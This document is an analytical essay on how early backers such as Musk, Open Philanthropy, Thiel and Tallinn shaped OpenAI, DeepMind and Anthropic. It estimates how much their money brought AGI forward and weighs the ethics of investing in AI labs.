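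Musk continued to help with recruitment after the launch. In February 2016 Brockman asked what to do about a candidate Facebook was paying $800,000 a year, and Musk replied, "Let's go higher." New staff could take their bonus in shares of SpaceX. Because the company was private, researchers could not simply buy the shares elsewhere, and another rich donor who matched the salaries could not have offered them.

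### Introductions

Musk could also get favours from other companies. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised it one of the first. Without the favour, OpenAI would presumably have got one some months later.

DeepMind benefited greatly from a chain of introductions. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel. By most accounts, Musk then met Hassabis in 2012 at a gathering for companies that Thiel's fund had backed. Musk boasted about DeepMind to Page, who may have first heard of it that way. Page's company, Google, then bought DeepMind. Musk may therefore have helped bring about the sale, which he later tried to stop.

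Musk's boast probably affected when Google approached DeepMind more than whether it did. Both companies were hiring from the same few university research groups, so Google would probably have found DeepMind soon anyway. Facebook found it too, although DeepMind's backers may have played a part in that, because Thiel sat on Facebook's board.

Tallinn connected DeepMind with the people who feared AI. He was a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, while sitting on DeepMind's board, so he could pass each side's views to the other. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought Hassabis and Musk together with many critics of AI.

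It is hard to point to anything DeepMind did differently as a result. Legg knew Yudkowsky before Tallinn invested, so DeepMind did not need Tallinn to tell it about the risks. The founders themselves came up with the safety terms in the Google deal. The conference may have made AI safety more respectable among researchers, but it did not make Musk and Hassabis allies, and Musk helped start a rival lab before the end of the year.

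### What Open Philanthropy's name was worth

Some people thought Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI mattered more as an endorsement than as money. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued roughly as follows:

1. The grant of $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's donors had announced.
2. So OpenAI didn't need the money, and must have given up a board seat in return for something else.
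3. The obvious candidate is visible support from a funder that people worried about AI respected.
4. So Open Philanthropy paid for its seat mainly with its reputation, which made the seat expensive.

Hoffman called this "mutual validation". One reader replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it didn't need anyone's endorsement. She couldn't think of anybody who trusted OpenAI more because of the grant. Another reader pointed out that donors had only pledged the billion, so $30 million might be a large share of the money OpenAI could spend. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because the grant would then substantially expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the risk from AI.

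The reader who doubted the billion was right. Open Philanthropy's first $10 million covered more than four months of OpenAI's spending, so OpenAI did need the money. The second step of Hoffman's argument therefore fails. The board seat was Open Philanthropy's idea, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have been seeking an endorsement.

But a grant can work as an endorsement even if nobody meant it to, and Hoffman was mainly worried about newcomers. He wrote that someone deciding a year later how to help with AI safety would see that Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI as part of its safety work. Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety organisations, and if they hadn't spoken out about OpenAI's problems, the newcomer would think that everyone agreed.

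Career advice of the time pointed such people towards OpenAI. In July 2017 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists, published an interview with Dario Amodei about OpenAI's work. In November 2018 it interviewed Daniel Ziegler, who had left a doctorate at Stanford to join OpenAI's safety team. Open Philanthropy was one of the main donors to 80,000 Hours, so a student who heard both praise OpenAI was not hearing two independent opinions.

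Even so, Amodei and Paul Christiano were at OpenAI before Open Philanthropy announced the grant. The chance to work with them probably attracted students interested in safety research more than a donor's name did. OpenAI's headcount is poor evidence of the grant's effect, because most of its staff did not work on safety and it was growing for many reasons. Better evidence would be a group of researchers who turned OpenAI down before March 2017 because they distrusted it, then accepted a similar offer afterwards. Without such evidence, the most likely answer is that the grant had a small effect on where safety researchers chose to work.

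Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have used its endorsement to bargain with OpenAI. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. This third-hand account suggests that he tried to influence the lab with money. If his public support was as valuable as Hoffman thought, a threat to withdraw it might have worked better. OpenAI set up its for-profit company the following year, and Karnofsky stayed on the board, so newcomers still saw him there even though he reportedly disliked the change.

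### What Musk's involvement cost OpenAI

Musk also took people from the lab he had helped to staff. In June 2017 he hired Andrej Karpathy to run Tesla's computer vision work. Karpathy was one of the eight people Musk had congratulated by email on the day OpenAI launched. Musk wrote that his colleagues at OpenAI were "gonna want to kill me", and Lopatto and Field quote him as saying, "I have an apology and a confession." That October he told a co-founder of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, to feel free to recruit directly from OpenAI.

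Musk was still on OpenAI's board at the time. At the trial he was asked whether recruiting its staff for Tesla had betrayed his duty to the lab, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk weighed offering Sam Altman a Tesla board seat, jury told*. The lab had about 55 people, so Karpathy alone was a serious loss.

Altman testified that Musk also damaged morale. According to Roth, in *Sam Altman says Elon Musk’s mind games were damaging OpenAI*, Musk made Brockman and Sutskever rank the researchers by their accomplishments and "take a chainsaw" to the list, which Altman said demotivated some key researchers and did "huge damage" to the culture. In Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), Brockman recalled Musk calling an early language model "stupid" and telling the people working on it that "kids on the internet could do a better job". Musk's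 judgement was poor as well as rude, since language models became OpenAI's most important work.

Altman testified that when Musk left the board in 2018, staff who disliked his "hardcore" approach were happier (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

As defendants, Altman and Brockman had good reason to make Musk sound like a burden. OpenAI's leaders were much kinder to him at the time. On New Year's Day 2018, Sutskever called Musk the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world" and thanked him for pushing OpenAI to build its own hardware, while Brockman wrote that it was an honour to work with him. That month Brockman also told Musk that staff were leaving almost entirely because of pay. None of this proves much, because they still hoped for his support and were unlikely to tell him that he was the problem.

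The 2017 fight over control also hurt the other founders' trust in each other. In the email that objected to Musk's terms, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they hadn't been able to "fully trust" his judgement during the negotiations, and asked whether AGI was really his main motive. According to Zilis, Altman had also "lost a lot of trust" in them and planned to take ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. They might have had the same argument without Musk, since any for-profit company would have needed a chief executive and owners. But more depended on the outcome because Musk demanded to run the company and hold most of its shares.

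Other backers could become competitors too, since a backer who knew the field well enough to help with recruits and introductions also knew how to start a lab. Reid Hoffman, who had covered OpenAI's bills after Musk stopped paying, co-founded a rival lab, Inflection, in 2022 with DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. Sutskever wrote that October that he felt betrayed.

### Is a name harder to replace than money?

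A lab can replace one large donation with several small ones, but ten little-known supporters may not reassure a nervous recruit as much as one famous supporter. In 2015 very few people had Musk's fame and money and were also willing to spend weeks trying to hire researchers. On this view, his name should have been harder to replace than his $5 million a quarter.

But Musk's name did not always attract researchers. In late 2017 he was considering an AI lab at Tesla, and a draft announcement said that people who wanted to do large-scale AI research "don't currently think of Tesla". Zilis testified that the plan "never got legs". Musk was at least as famous then as in 2015, and Tesla could pay well, but it lacked a group of admired AI researchers and a public mission to build AGI for everyone's benefit. Musk's name seems to have attracted researchers to OpenAI because OpenAI had both.

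A lab's success can also make its backers look more important than they were. People now treat an early investment in DeepMind or OpenAI as a sign of foresight, partly because those labs did well. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the court that his company took the risk "when no one else was willing to sponsor this fledgling lab", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*, although Khosla had already invested $50 million by then.

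OpenAI's old job offers could help to separate the effect of Musk's name from that of the lab's own success. If his name attracted people, candidates offered the same job and pay should have accepted more often when they knew he was involved. Acceptances should also have fallen after he left. If the lab's success attracted them, acceptances should have risen after its program beat top Dota players in August 2017 and barely changed when Musk resigned six months later. The same test would work for investors, using the dates when each one first showed interest.

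What happened after Musk left fits the second pattern better, at least by 2018. That January he threatened to "publicly reduce my association" with OpenAI unless it changed, and in February he resigned from the board. The lab kept its main projects and soon attracted Khosla and Microsoft. By then Sutskever and his colleagues were well known for their work at OpenAI, and recruits could judge the lab by its results, which they couldn't do when it launched in December 2015. On the day of the launch, the founders were still waiting to hear whether Sutskever would join.

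## How much sooner did AI arrive because of this money?

"I fear I may have done some things to accelerate [AI]," Musk told investors at a Tesla event in March 2023, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming '$30B market cap for-profit'*. He did not say by how much, and nobody has a reliable figure for any of the backers.

To estimate how much sooner AI arrived because of this money, we would need to know how much more work the money let a lab do, how much that work sped up everyone else, and how much sooner a faster field reaches AGI. Each of these is harder to measure than the one before.

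### From money to a lab's work

Judging by OpenAI's accounts, the lab would have had to spend about 22% less in 2017 and 2018 without Open Philanthropy's grant or any replacement. If its output had fallen in proportion, it would have been a little over five months behind by the end of 2018. But a lab that is short of money usually cuts its least promising work first. If output grows only with the square root of spending, a 22% cut reduces output by 12%, or just under three months' work. Brockman's note that more dollars would not have made OpenAI move faster implies an even shorter delay.

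The delay would have depended more on which projects OpenAI cut. According to Hao's book, OpenAI's robotics team was expensive and kept having trouble with the hardware of its robotic hand. Dropping that project would hardly have slowed the language models and might have freed people to work on them. Cutting GPT-1, which attracted little attention at the time, could have delayed GPT-2 and the demonstration that won over Bill Gates. But OpenAI would probably have kept GPT-1, because it needed very little computing power compared with its successors.

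### From one lab to the rest of the field

The best evidence on this step concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates when experts would have expected such a model. The average trend in computing power for training pointed to June 2022, but leading models often use ten times as much as the trend predicts, and allowing for that moved the date to July 2020. A researcher who had trained large language models told Cottier that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs towards such models about a year early, which would mean May 2021. Cottier weighted these dates at 30%, 50% and 20% respectively and estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months early, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 5 and 17 months.

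Cottier thought this range was probably too narrow. His three estimates run from 2 to 25 months, so the average depends heavily on the weights. He also thought June 2022 was probably too late, because it is a forecast for an average model, not the most expensive one. Without that date, the weighted average falls to about five months.

A model can arrive earlier than it otherwise would have without speeding up other developers. For GPT-3, Cottier's best guess was that knowing about the model brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. He couldn't tell whether DeepMind and Google reacted to inside knowledge, the published paper or the excitement that followed.

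Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues there had started building larger language models soon after Irving joined in October 2019, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". OpenAI may have influenced that early start as well, because Irving had just come from OpenAI and, according to Hao, brought a memo arguing for this kind of work.

Rivals caught up with GPT-3 at very different speeds. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reports that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication, while Meta took 23 months to release one as good as GPT-3 to outside researchers. These gaps don't measure how much GPT-3 sped up its rivals, because without GPT-3 to copy, DeepMind might have built Gopher on the same date or might have taken another year.

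Google had enough money to train a model like GPT-3, which Cottier estimated would cost roughly $1 million to $10 million. He thought OpenAI got there first mainly because it was willing to spend that much on one model. OpenAI therefore influenced its rivals mainly by showing them that the expense was worthwhile. In this way, a small donation could have a large effect on the field if it paid for a result that persuaded much richer companies to spend their own money.

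OpenAI tried to slow the spread of its methods. It held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months longer than usual, Cottier guesses, and did not release its training software. A senior member of OpenAI played down the delay: "But it's months, it doesn't really count." But if GPT-3 sped up its rivals by only six months, a four-month delay was substantial. Keeping the software private achieved less, because Meta and several other developers used free tools that Nvidia had published for training very large models.

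### From a faster field to AGI

Suppose a lab's success permanently raises the computing power that companies put into AI by a fraction *x*. If that computing power was already doubling every *T* months, the increase brings later levels forward by

$$t = T \log_2(1 + x)$$

months. Global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to an Epoch AI finding listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. At that rate, 5% more computing power saves only 15 days. Things that grow more slowly are worth more: if the number of skilled researchers doubles every three years, 5% more of them saves two and a half months.

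AGI may depend on more than such quantities. One critic of OpenAI imagines two extreme cases. If AGI arrives whenever chips become cheap enough, OpenAI's work changed only the timing of the weaker systems that come before it. If AGI needs a series of discoveries, each dependent on the last, making one a year early can bring AGI a year closer. The critic thinks the real world is nearer to the second case. The nearer it is to the first, the less of any head start in language models carries over to AGI.

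### What people have estimated

Most of the published estimates come from arguments on internet forums, where people offered them as guesses. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave his estimate in July 2023 in the discussion of Remmelt's *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023). Paul Christiano had given one a few months earlier in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). The post defended his work on training AI with people's ratings of its answers, a method OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

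| Without this | This would have come later | By how much | Who thinks so |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety-minded staff at OpenAI | AGI | 6 months to 3 years | Greenblatt |
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million | AGI | "relatively tiny" | Greenblatt |
| the release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano |
| Anthropic | AGI | 3 to 5 months | a critic of Anthropic |
| OpenAI's decisions to scale up GPT-2 and train it on people's ratings | something like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years | a critic of OpenAI |

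The last estimate is at least 39 times as long as Christiano's, but the two are estimates of different things. Christiano asked when AGI would come if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT to itself, with all the earlier research already done. The critic asked when a good chatbot would have come if OpenAI had never done some of that research. Both could be right if the chatbot came years early but AGI is still held up by other things.

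Christiano was answering a critic who thought ChatGPT had the same effect as another $10 billion of investment in AI. The critic's rough guess was that total investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so another $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano thought this would bring AGI one or two weeks closer. The formula above gives almost the same answer, 6 to 15 days, if computing power determines how fast AI advances. The critic replied that the extra money was probably three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because companies would aim more of it directly at AGI. That would raise the effect to three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

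### How much speed is safety worth?

Greenblatt thought the grant to OpenAI was quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had ever made, because the board seat that came with it gave Open Philanthropy influence. A commenter, NickLaing, objected that Greenblatt had ignored the race to build dangerous AI. NickLaing wrote that the grant could have done more harm than good if it had contributed even 0.001% to speeding up that race.

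Greenblatt replied that speeding up the race by 0.001% to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment "seems like an amazingly good trade to me", but added that the real speed-up was probably far larger. NickLaing's instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than a 5% greater focus on safety would do good, but he said a decent counterargument could change his mind.

If AGI is ten years away, a race 0.001% faster brings it forward by about 53 minutes, and one 0.1% faster by less than four days. Almost anyone who thinks OpenAI's safety work is useful would give up 53 minutes for more of it. Greenblatt's own estimate for the safety-minded staff is far larger, at 5% to 30% of those ten years, or six months to three years.

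He did not blame the grant for all of that, because most of these people would have worked at OpenAI anyway. But his lowest figure was six months, and if the grant's endorsement was responsible for just 2% of that, it sped up the race by 0.1%, which NickLaing thought would outweigh a 5% greater focus on safety. Greenblatt was probably right that the recruits mattered more than the cash, so his favourable verdict on the grant depends on how many people it attracted, which nobody has measured.

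The benefit is no easier to measure. Neither man defined "5% more focused", which could refer to staff, computing power or the attention of OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had just promised to devote 20% of its computing power over four years to the alignment of superhuman AI, and another commenter took this as a sign that the grant had worked. Someone later pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, while the amount developers used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's supply grew at that rate, it would be about 300 times larger after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 supply would be less than a thousandth of the supply in 2027.

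### A worked example

We can put the steps together for the Open Philanthropy grant with a simple formula:

$$A = s \times (1 - r) \times m$$

Here *A* is how much sooner AGI comes because of the grant, *m* is the number of months by which the whole lab brought AGI forward, *s* is the grant's share of the lab's money, and *r* is the share of the grant that others would have replaced.

The grant's share was about 3% if we count Microsoft's first $1 billion together with the donations, but 25% if we compare the grant's first two payments with what OpenAI spent in 2017 and 2018. For the lab's effect, one month is the top of Christiano's range for ChatGPT, six months is Cottier's guess about OpenAI's rivals, and five years is the middle of the critic's range for a chatbot. The five-year figure is generous because it assumes that AGI comes forward by as much as the chatbot did. The other values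 are guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant's share of the lab's money | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Share that nobody would have replaced | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Months by which the lab brought AGI forward | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| **Result, changing all three** | **about 4 hours** | **9 days** | **13.5 months** |
| Result, changing only the grant's share | 3 days | 9 days | 23 days |
| Result, changing only replacement | 4 days | 9 days | 16 days |
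| Result, changing only the lab's effect | 1.5 days | 9 days | 3 months |

The answer depends mostly on OpenAI's effect on the field. If the middle values for the grant are right, the result could be anywhere from a day and a half to three months, even if we knew exactly what was in OpenAI's accounts and who else would have paid. People arguing about whether the grant sped up AI would therefore learn more by studying how Google and others reacted to OpenAI than by studying the grant. The extreme results are unlikely because they require all three inputs to be extreme at once.

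The same arithmetic gives larger effects for backers who supplied more of a lab's money. Musk complained that he had given 70% of OpenAI's early donations. With the middle values for the other inputs, donations on that scale would have brought AGI about two months closer. FTX supplied 71% of the money Anthropic raised by April 2022, and others might have replaced 20% to 40% of FTX's share in the first year. If Anthropic brought AGI three to five months closer, as its critic thinks, FTX was responsible for roughly one to three months of that.

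This probably overstates FTX's effect. The critic thought Anthropic had mattered mostly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner, and Anthropic might have built the first Claude without FTX. The formula treats every dollar alike, even though some pay for things a lab would have done anyway. It understates Thiel's effect if DeepMind would never have opened without him, because his money was then responsible for everything the lab did, whatever share of its funding he supplied.

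### One lab leading to another

Thiel's money helped start DeepMind, and Google's purchase of DeepMind helped persuade Musk to start OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, and ChatGPT led larger companies to spend far more on AI. If each event needed the one before it, a $2.25 million investment in 2010 was responsible for much of the AI industry, but some of these connections are much stronger than others.

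The connection between DeepMind and OpenAI is fairly weak. Musk wanted a counterweight to Google, and DeepMind made Google look more powerful. But Google would have been a leader in AI without DeepMind, and it already employed Sutskever. Larry Page would have had the same opinions about humans and machines. Altman also says he had the idea for a lab before he took it to Musk. So something like OpenAI could well have started without DeepMind, though Musk might have been less eager to fund it.

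Anthropic depended much more on OpenAI. Its founders had worked together there and learned how to train very large models. Hao writes that they felt they had to leave quickly, because training costs were rising so fast that they would soon be unable to start a competitor. Without OpenAI, they might have done similar work elsewhere, but probably not together and not by 2021.

ChatGPT clearly affected its rivals' timing. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. In one week that March, OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft said it was already using the model in its Bing search engine, and Google announced AI features for Gmail and Docs. Google already had the researchers and the language models, so ChatGPT mostly made Google more urgent about turning its models into products.

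A backer's responsibility shrinks quickly along such a chain. As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 60% chance that DeepMind needed Thiel, and a 40% chance that OpenAI needed DeepMind. The chance that OpenAI needed Thiel is then 24%. If OpenAI brought AGI six months closer, Thiel's expected effect through OpenAI is about six weeks. That is still nearly five times the middle estimate for Open Philanthropy's $30 million, so a small investment at the start of the chain can matter more than a large gift later on.

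Adding such figures together would be a mistake, because several people may each be responsible for the same six months. The chain of events also includes some that may have slowed AI down. Anyone who holds Thiel responsible for ChatGPT should also give him some credit for the months in which Anthropic kept Claude private.

The chain also goes back further than Thiel. Remmelt listed conferences, career advice and public arguments about AGI among the ways the safety community had helped the labs. Estimates that include all of this are much larger and even less certain. In one discussion of how much the community around the LessWrong forum had sped up AGI, one participant had thought the usual estimates were 10 to 40 years. Another gave only a 3% chance that the speedup was more than 10 years.

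### Does a head start last?

There are good reasons to think that the effects of early funding fade. Other companies were doing their own research, and Cottier counted nine models like GPT-3 from other developers before ChatGPT came out. As chips became cheaper, more organisations could afford to train such a model, so one would eventually have done so without OpenAI. The early donations are also tiny compared with today's spending. Donors gave OpenAI $133.2 million in five years. By one critic's count, companies now invest more than $600 billion a year in AI, enough to match those donations every two hours.

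Some of the causes of recent progress are also much newer than the early funding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links a recent acceleration to models that reason at length before answering, heavier use of training by trial and error, and more computing power for each answer, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. But the early labs contributed to these newer methods. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024.

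A head start persists if each advance depends on the one before. If GPT-3 came six months early and everything after it did too, AGI will also come six months early, however much companies spend in the meantime. The head start shrinks if the field would have caught up anyway. If a quarter of what remains disappears each year, a six-month head start in 2020 shrinks to about one month by 2026. If it grows by 10% a year instead, it reaches nearly 11 months by 2026.

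Some critics expect the speedup to grow, because an earlier product attracts earlier investment, which pays for more chips and researchers. A defender of the careful labs objected that most of this investment would have come before AGI anyway, so if ChatGPT made everything happen three months sooner, AGI would arrive only three months sooner. The objection seems right unless the early money caused something that would otherwise never have happened, such as a third lab competing with the other two.

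It also applies to AI that helps to build AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's staff wrote their own code in its first years, but by 2025 and 2026 AI agents could write and edit whole files. A field that gets such agents six months early can use them to build the next models six months early. If progress keeps speeding up, the gap between the field's systems and those it would otherwise have had at the same date will keep growing, but the head start will still be six months.

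The same defender had worried more about acceleration in mid-2022 than in 2023. By 2023, ChatGPT was already out, and another careful lab seemed less likely to speed anyone up. Even if the defender is right, investors in Anthropic's first two rounds put in their money before ChatGPT's release, when another lab could still noticeably speed up AI development.

The early head start seems most likely to have lasted in chips. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, and companies ordered far more of them after ChatGPT showed that people wanted the product. If they placed those orders two years sooner than they otherwise would have, some of today's computing power exists because of OpenAI. The current level of spending is therefore poor evidence that the early money no longer matters, because the early money may have helped cause that spending. How much it helped depends on how soon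 another company would have released something similar. The critic of OpenAI thought it would have taken three to seven years, while someone else in the same debate thought Google and others were only about six months away.

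## If others would have paid anyway, is the funder cleared?

Even if Tallinn is right that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic without him, a critic can still say that he was wrong to fund it. Courts don't let off a getaway driver because the gang had a second driver ready. But Tallinn also defends himself by saying that he spends what he earns from AI on making it safer.

### "Someone else will"

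The British philosopher Glover (1975) examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that nobody should do such work, but says that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover expected most people not to take the excuse very seriously in cases like this. Yet he thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute, because the weapons get made either way.

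People also excuse themselves by saying that their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered this with a story (Pomona College, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, 2021). A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred baked beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has harmed someone. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover concluded that if a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. He called this the principle of divisibility.

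The principle is a reply to a small donor to OpenAI who says his cheque was too small to matter, but not to Tallinn, who probably supplied over a third of Anthropic's first round. Tallinn says others would have replaced his money, and if so, there is no extra harm to divide among the funders.

Parfit's reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) comes closer. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that nobody harmed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He defined the set by finding the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if all of them had acted differently.

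For Anthropic, the answer depends on who would have replaced each funder. If Tallinn and Moskovitz would each have replaced the other's money, they are like the two gunmen, and neither can use the other as an excuse. But if venture capitalists would have replaced both, Anthropic would have got its money even if both men had refused, and they are cleared as a pair under Parfit's test. Tallinn claims this was true in 2021, and the good terms Anthropic got make it plausible. The same defence would be much weaker for FTX in 2022, when few others would have paid.

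Some objections don't depend on consequences. Glover saw a difference between someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, and someone who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) contains the reply that failing to do your part is unfair even when nobody has to work harder. An investor who thought worried people should stay out of AGI labs, but bought shares because one more investor changed nothing, would be leaving the restraint to others. Tallinn doesn't seem to think worried people should stay out, so critics first have to persuade him of that.

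### Jobs and shares

Effective altruists turned a version of the excuse into career advice. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argued in 2014 that people choosing a job should compare themselves with whoever would get it instead. A banker who gives away half her salary may do more good than a charity worker, even if banking does some harm, because the bank would otherwise have hired someone who kept the money. MacAskill had earlier encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away.

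If someone turns down a job, the person hired instead will rarely do it equally well, since an employer usually picks the candidate it expects to do the work best. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, later advised that in nearly all cases people should not take a seriously harmful job in order to do good with the money.

Investors face a similar question. Someone who buys Microsoft shares on the stock exchange gives Microsoft nothing, because the money goes to the seller. If many ethical investors refuse to buy, the share price may fall, and the company then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. But the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in 2021 that this effect is too small to change what companies do. They thought ethical investors would achieve more by buying shares and voting them.

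Their estimate is for large public companies with many possible buyers. Tallinn and Moskovitz bought new shares from a small private company, so their money went straight to the lab and a refusal could have mattered more. The advice about votes also fits them badly, since Tallinn took no board seat. Moskovitz was a board observer, who can attend meetings but not vote, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Jacobine's (2026) *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

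### Tallinn's policy

In September 2025 Tallinn summed up his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He said he was open to a better policy, provided it took into account that prominent founders raise money easily without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances faster.

The last point is a reason to hold AI shares in particular. Let *R* be what a dollar invested becomes, and *V* the good that a dollar of safety giving then does. The expected good from each dollar invested is

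$$E[RV] = E[R]\,E[V] + \operatorname{Cov}(R,V)$$

The covariance is positive if the shares pay most when safety money is most useful. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. AI shares pay ten times the stake if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, while an ordinary fund pays five times the stake either way. If a dollar spent on safety does two units of good in the fast case and one in the slow case, each dollar invested in AI shares does 10 units of good on average, compared with 7.5 for the fund.

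This advantage can disappear if many donors own the same shares. When Anthropic does well, its founders, staff and early investors become richer together, and the best safety projects may already have money. If a safety dollar does only half a unit of good in the fast case, AI shares do 2.5 units and the fund does 3.75. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about seven times the value of Tallinn's whole stake, though the founders haven't promised all of it to AI safety.

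Tallinn has also admitted that he can't easily sell shares in private companies, so his policy "does not work too well" if AGI comes very soon. Yet he expects to need the money most if progress is fast.

### When does the trade do more good than harm?

We can write the trade as a formula. An investor puts *X* dollars into a lab, and each dollar becomes *R* dollars. He gives a fraction *f* of the gain to AI safety. Nobody would have replaced a fraction *d* of his stake, so the lab has *dX* more than it would have had without him. Finally, *h* is the number of dollars of safety giving it takes to make up for the harm done by one extra dollar for the lab. The net good, measured in dollars of safety giving, is

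$$N = X\,[f(R-1) - dh]$$

So the trade does more good than harm if

$$h < \frac{f(R-1)}{d}$$

Suppose an investor puts in $10 million, expects to triple it and will give half the gain to safety. If others would have replaced 90% of his stake, the lab gets an extra $1 million and safety gets $10 million. He should invest if $10 of safety giving does more good than an extra dollar for the lab does harm.

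| Case | *R* | *f* | *d* | Worth it if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest hopes, mostly replaceable | 3 | 50% | 10% | 10 |
| Modest hopes, irreplaceable | 3 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Tallinn's stake at the listing price, mostly replaceable | 260 | 50% | 10% | about 1,300 |
| Tallinn's stake at the listing price, irreplaceable | 260 | 50% | 100% | about 130 |
| FTX's stake | 2.7 | 0% | any | 0 |

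Tallinn's *R* comes from *Forbes*'s estimates that he invested about $60 million and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the listing. The values of *f* and *d* in his rows are guesses. With a return that large, the trade looks good even if each extra dollar for Anthropic did a hundred times as much harm as a dollar spent on safety does good.

But the formula doesn't determine *h*, which is a judgement about what AI labs do to the world. People who think Anthropic makes AI safer would give *h* a negative value, so for them investing is good even if no one donates anything. Others think no amount of safety research could make up for AGI arriving sooner. For them *h* has no upper limit, and no profit could justify the investment. The size of the return matters only to people between these two views.

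The policy also looks better in hindsight than it could have in 2021. Nobody could have counted on a 260-fold return then, and NDTV Profit relays a report that Tallinn didn't expect a profit. If so, *R* − 1 was zero or less in his own forecast, and planned donations can't have justified this investment. He would have needed his other reason, that his money kept out investors who didn't care about safety.

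The safety field also can't absorb unlimited money. At Tallinn's 2024 rate of giving, $15.6 billion would last about 300 years. If safety groups could make good use of only another $1 billion from him, that would be about $17 for each dollar he invested, and the threshold for *h* in the mostly replaceable case would fall from about 1,300 to 170. If the investor with modest hopes would have doubled his money in an ordinary fund, only his return above that counts, so his threshold falls from 10 to 5.

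Replacement also helps Tallinn's case because whoever replaced him would have received the gain. According to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026), two venture capital firms that invested in Anthropic came out of the listing with even more than he did. Such firms pass most of their profits to the institutions and rich people whose money they manage, and few of those would give half to AI safety. But Tallinn thinks Anthropic might have got a better price from someone else. In that case, it would have issued fewer shares, and some of his gain would have gone to its other owners, including founders who have promised to give most of theirs away.

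### If worried investors all refused

Tallinn has conceded that asking why someone worried about AI invests in it is "a fair criticism from the FDT perspective." FDT is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if setting the output of every decision procedure like its own. An investor following it would ask what happens if everyone who reasons the same way also refuses to invest, instead of asking, as most people would, what happens if they alone refuse.

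The answer can depend heavily on how many investors refuse. Suppose ten worried investors are ready to put $10 million each into a lab, and outsiders would replace up to $60 million of it. If one investor refuses, outsiders fill the gap and *d* is zero. If all ten refuse, the lab gets $60 million instead of $100 million. Each investor's share of the $40 million shortfall is $4 million, so *d* is 0.4. The lab loses money only if at least seven of the ten refuse, so it isn't enough for just some of the others to reason alike.

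Tallinn gave Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose work on decision theory influenced FDT, as an example of someone who did refuse. Dai wrote that he declined Anthropic's invitation to invest in its first round because he didn't want to signal that another AI lab was a good idea, or that he thought its leaders would be careful enough. Anthropic had invited a number of people from effective altruism and the LessWrong forum, and he suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement.

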